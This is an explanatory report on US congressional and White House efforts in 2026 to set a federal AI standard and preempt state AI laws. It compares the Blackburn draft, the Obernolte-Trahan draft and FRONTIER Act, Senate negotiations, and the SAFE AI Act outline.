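House Republican leaders endorsed the framework the day it came out. Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and three committee chairmen issued a joint statement urging Congress to act so the country could beat China. The Internet & Television Association and NetChoice, whose members include Google and Amazon, also approved, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice compared the framework to the light regulation he credited with enabling the internet's growth.

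Hawley's support was more surprising, since he had opposed preemption in the defense bill a few months earlier. He said at the Axios event that the framework was "a very different thing" from the moratorium because it called for a federal standard instead of just blocking state laws. That is true of the framework's approach to children and electricity bills, but its treatment of AI development is much closer to the moratorium.

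Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the framework would give technology companies another chance to launch harmful products "with no accountability". He overstates the case, because fraud and consumer protection laws would remain. His concern applies better to the third limit and to part I's warning against "open-ended liability".

Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* argued that the framework concentrated on issues that matter most to Republican voters and left out algorithmic bias, biological risks, loss of control over AI and large-scale job losses. Preemption gave Democrats another reason to be skeptical. At Kratsios's January hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California had opposed it while Congress did "nothing to pass legislation ourselves".

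Republicans also disagreed about the details. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) described divisions over copyright, data centers and whether to hold platforms liable for harm to children. That week, Meta and YouTube were found liable in a Los Angeles court for making their products addictive. Hawley, who wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors, called the verdict "hugely significant." Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican who favored preemption, played down the verdict.

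ZwillGen thought broad preemption might be the part of the framework Congress was least likely to pass, because members often stay loyal to their states. The White House kept trying to make preemption more appealing, and by June was negotiating to pair it with children's online safety legislation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

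## Has Congress acted on the recommendations?

Congress had not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026. Members of both parties had proposed national rules for the most advanced models, and some of those proposals would override state laws, but none had won enough support to pass. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers starting in January 2027, which makes preemption on the White House's terms much less likely.

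### Blackburn's discussion draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, released a discussion draft of her "Trump America AI Act" on 18 March, two days before the framework came out. Members of Congress circulate discussion drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill. The law firm Alston & Bird found that Blackburn's draft generally reflected the framework's priorities, with notable differences on copyright and on lawsuits against technology companies.

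The copyright difference is the sharper of the two. Suppose a songwriter sues a company for training a music model on her songs. The company would probably argue fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The framework would leave the question to the judge, but Blackburn's draft would state in law that training on copyrighted works is not fair use. Under Blackburn's draft, the songwriter would still have to prove that the company copied her songs, but the company would lose its best defense.

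The framework sought to limit lawsuits against AI developers, but Blackburn's draft treats their liability differently. The draft would also repeal Section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Repeal would greatly affect social networks, but its effect on chatbots is harder to predict because a company whose model wrote a harmful message may not have that protection now.

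Blackburn, a Republican, wanted a national AI law and named her draft after Trump. She said she had worked on it with the White House for months, but it still set tougher rules for AI companies than the White House wanted. Its copyright provision would also be very costly for some of the companies that had lobbied hardest for preemption.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan attempt, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them.

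The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI and how companies deploy it. This preemption is much narrower than the framework's, which would also limit state rules on the use of AI and has no end date.

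A document from Trahan's office listed some of the laws the draft would affect. The draft would preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of another California law on watermarking AI-generated content. It would "federalize" the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. But state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards, which they could not do if Congress simply struck down their states' laws.

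The line between development and deployment would still be disputed. For example, a state might ban companies from offering children a chatbot that engages in romantic role-play. That looks like a rule about deployment, but if the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, a company could argue that the state is really regulating development. The word "specifically" would support the state's case, since its law doesn't mention training, but a court might have to decide.

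In return for preemption, the draft would put real duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* considers these the most important provisions for many AI companies. Each large developer would have to publish a framework explaining:

- whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage
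- how the company protects its unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- how it responds to serious safety incidents
- how it manages the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight

The largest developers would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The maximum fine for a month-long violation would be about 6% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.1% for one with $30 billion in revenue.

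The White House framework had proposed almost none of this. Obernolte and Trahan kept the framework's limit on state regulation of AI development, shortened it to three years, and added the federal safety rules that Sacks and Kratsios had left out.

### Who objected, and why

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, Tech Times reported. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also found opposition among industry groups. By mid-June, the draft had met "withering criticism from key Democrats and Republicans", according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

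Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had started running ads against it in Trahan's home state before the draft came out. Carson mainly argued that the draft would turn the states' minimum protections into a national maximum while the technology was changing quickly. This fairly describes what would happen to rules on AI development, because a state that discovered a new danger in how companies train models could do nothing about it until the three-year ban expired or Congress acted.

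Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control over AI, but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". He complained that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. That objection is weaker against the draft than against the framework, because most such laws concern how companies offer AI to the public, and the draft would leave those in force.

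A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, the research group that also published Bullock's analysis of the order, recommended that Congress not pass the draft as written. It described the draft as a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it", but said that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. It also noted that Obernolte had moved a long way since supporting the 2025 moratorium.

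### The bills in play by September

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety provisions into a formal bill on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and place heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors said uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules.

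Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of Trahan's Democratic allies, pushed for a committee vote in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted to add provisions on containing AI models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating their own bill but had not published a text. The known details come from a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Stan (2026) summarized the report for The Next Web in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would override state AI laws and create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal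 of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

If the report is accurate, Cruz was considering much stronger federal regulation than he had offered in 2025. Stronger rules might attract Democrats but would take the bill further from the framework. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts.

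Two other bipartisan bills dealt with safety:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers, including loss of control.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch", and wanted to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

These were a few of the dozens of AI bills that members had introduced in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

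Industry warnings about the national security risks of advanced models had made AI legislation seem more urgent by then. But Trump called the issue a "hoax" on social media and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police". Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote.

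Trump's position made preemption harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed some Democratic votes, and federal safety rules were the obvious thing to offer. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Trump rejected new restrictions on AI companies, which ruled out much of what Democrats might have accepted in exchange.

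Cruz had already canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By 28 September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### What the states did meanwhile

State legislatures continued to take up AI, and nearly every state that held a session in 2026 considered legislation on it, as Jones noted when announcing the technology trade group's December report. California enacted several laws on chatbots and on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of real people.

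By 22 October, three states had enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI. California's and New York's legislatures passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with a tougher law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety policy, so a company with a weak policy could still pass.

The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, so Republicans voted for it despite Trump's order. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, was not worried about the threats in the order. "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent," she told the Associated Press.

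*Toward a Federal Framework*, by CSIS, a Washington research group on security and international policy, compared state bills on advanced AI models through June 2026. It found that the most restrictive bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. This weakens the case for urgent preemption, since the enacted laws require much of what companies already do. But it also makes a federal law easier to write, and CSIS thought the state laws could serve as a blueprint.

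The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have replaced the three laws on advanced models, including the audit requirement in Illinois. It would probably have left most of California's new chatbot laws alone, because they mainly concern products offered to the public. Even if Congress had passed the draft, it would have only partly resolved the trade group's complaint about inconsistent state rules, since companies would have had a single set of rules for building models but still many for selling them.

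### The White House after the September accord

In June, the White House said it was "eager to work with partners" to enact its framework, ABC News reported. But its own new policies on advanced AI were voluntary. Trump signed an executive order that month setting up federal reviews of new models, and on 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies.

The accord does not preempt state laws. A company that signed it still has to hire an auditor under Illinois law and publish a summary of its training data under California law, so AI companies have as much reason as before to want a federal statute. The White House does not appear to have withdrawn the framework or given up on preemption, and the December 2025 order still directs agencies to act against state laws. The White House also does not appear to have endorsed any of the main bills on advanced models.

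The accord could help the White House argue that states don't need to regulate AI because companies have already promised to behave responsibly. It is less useful for persuading Democrats in Congress, who objected to replacing enforceable state laws with weak federal ones. The accord is even weaker than those federal laws because no attorney general can enforce it.

### The November proposals

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a proposed national law that would still let states set stricter rules. It would require developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. The government could fine violators and, in an emergency, stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

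Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). For example, if the federal law gave companies fifteen days to report an incident and Illinois gave them three, they would have to meet the Illinois deadline. Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her support matters because the White House had pressed Utah Republicans not to pass state AI laws.

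The outline is nearly the opposite of what the framework recommended. It would give companies a national standard, but not the only one. It was still an outline, and Beyer said the three members were seeking advice on the text.

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, as Targeted News Service reported.

| Proposal | State AI laws it would override | Main safety rules for developers of advanced models |
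|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Laws on AI development, undue burdens on lawful uses, and penalties for misuse by others, with carve-outs and no end date | None |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June | Laws on AI development, for three years | Public safety frameworks, audits, and fines of up to $1 million a day |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks, September | Some or all state AI laws, with no text published | A duty of care, and possible federal power to block a model's release |
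| SAFE AI Act outline, November | None that give stronger protection than the federal law | Safety frameworks, incident reports, fines, and emergency power to stop a model |

### The last weeks of the old Congress

Trump signed an energy law on 3 December that overlaps with the framework's recommendation for faster federal permits. The law shortens environmental reviews for energy projects and requires the most thorough kind for fewer projects, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026). Data centers need a lot of electricity, so faster approval of power projects should help them. But the law covers energy projects in general, so it is weak evidence that Congress was following the White House's advice on AI.

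Congress could also add AI legislation to the annual defense bill. Congressional leaders had kept preemption out of the previous year's bill, which Fisher Phillips' *Congress again drops bid to block state AI laws* described as a setback for Trump. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the House had passed its version of the 2027 bill by mid-October 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

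The AI proposal that attracted attention in September was an antitrust exemption, not a measure on state laws. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add it to the defense bill. Such an exemption could let rival companies agree on safety measures, such as delaying a dangerous model, without being sued for colluding. After the elections, Democrats had even less reason to accept preemption in the bill, since they could wait a few weeks and negotiate from the majority.

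### What the elections change

Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so Obernolte and Trahan will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will also decide which bills reach a vote. Cantwell, a leading opponent of the 2025 moratorium, will probably succeed Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which wrote the moratorium.

Democratic control doesn't rule out preemption. In September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI, even though her bill would preempt some state laws. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

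Trump can still veto any bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. He would have little reason to sign a bill like the SAFE AI Act, which would create safety rules he has called unnecessary and leave stricter state laws in place. He might accept some federal rules if the bill also preempted state laws, but Democrats would then want those rules to be strong. A narrow bargain like the one the Institute for Law & AI recommended is possible, but the closest attempt so far drew opposition from both parties, the industry and the unions.
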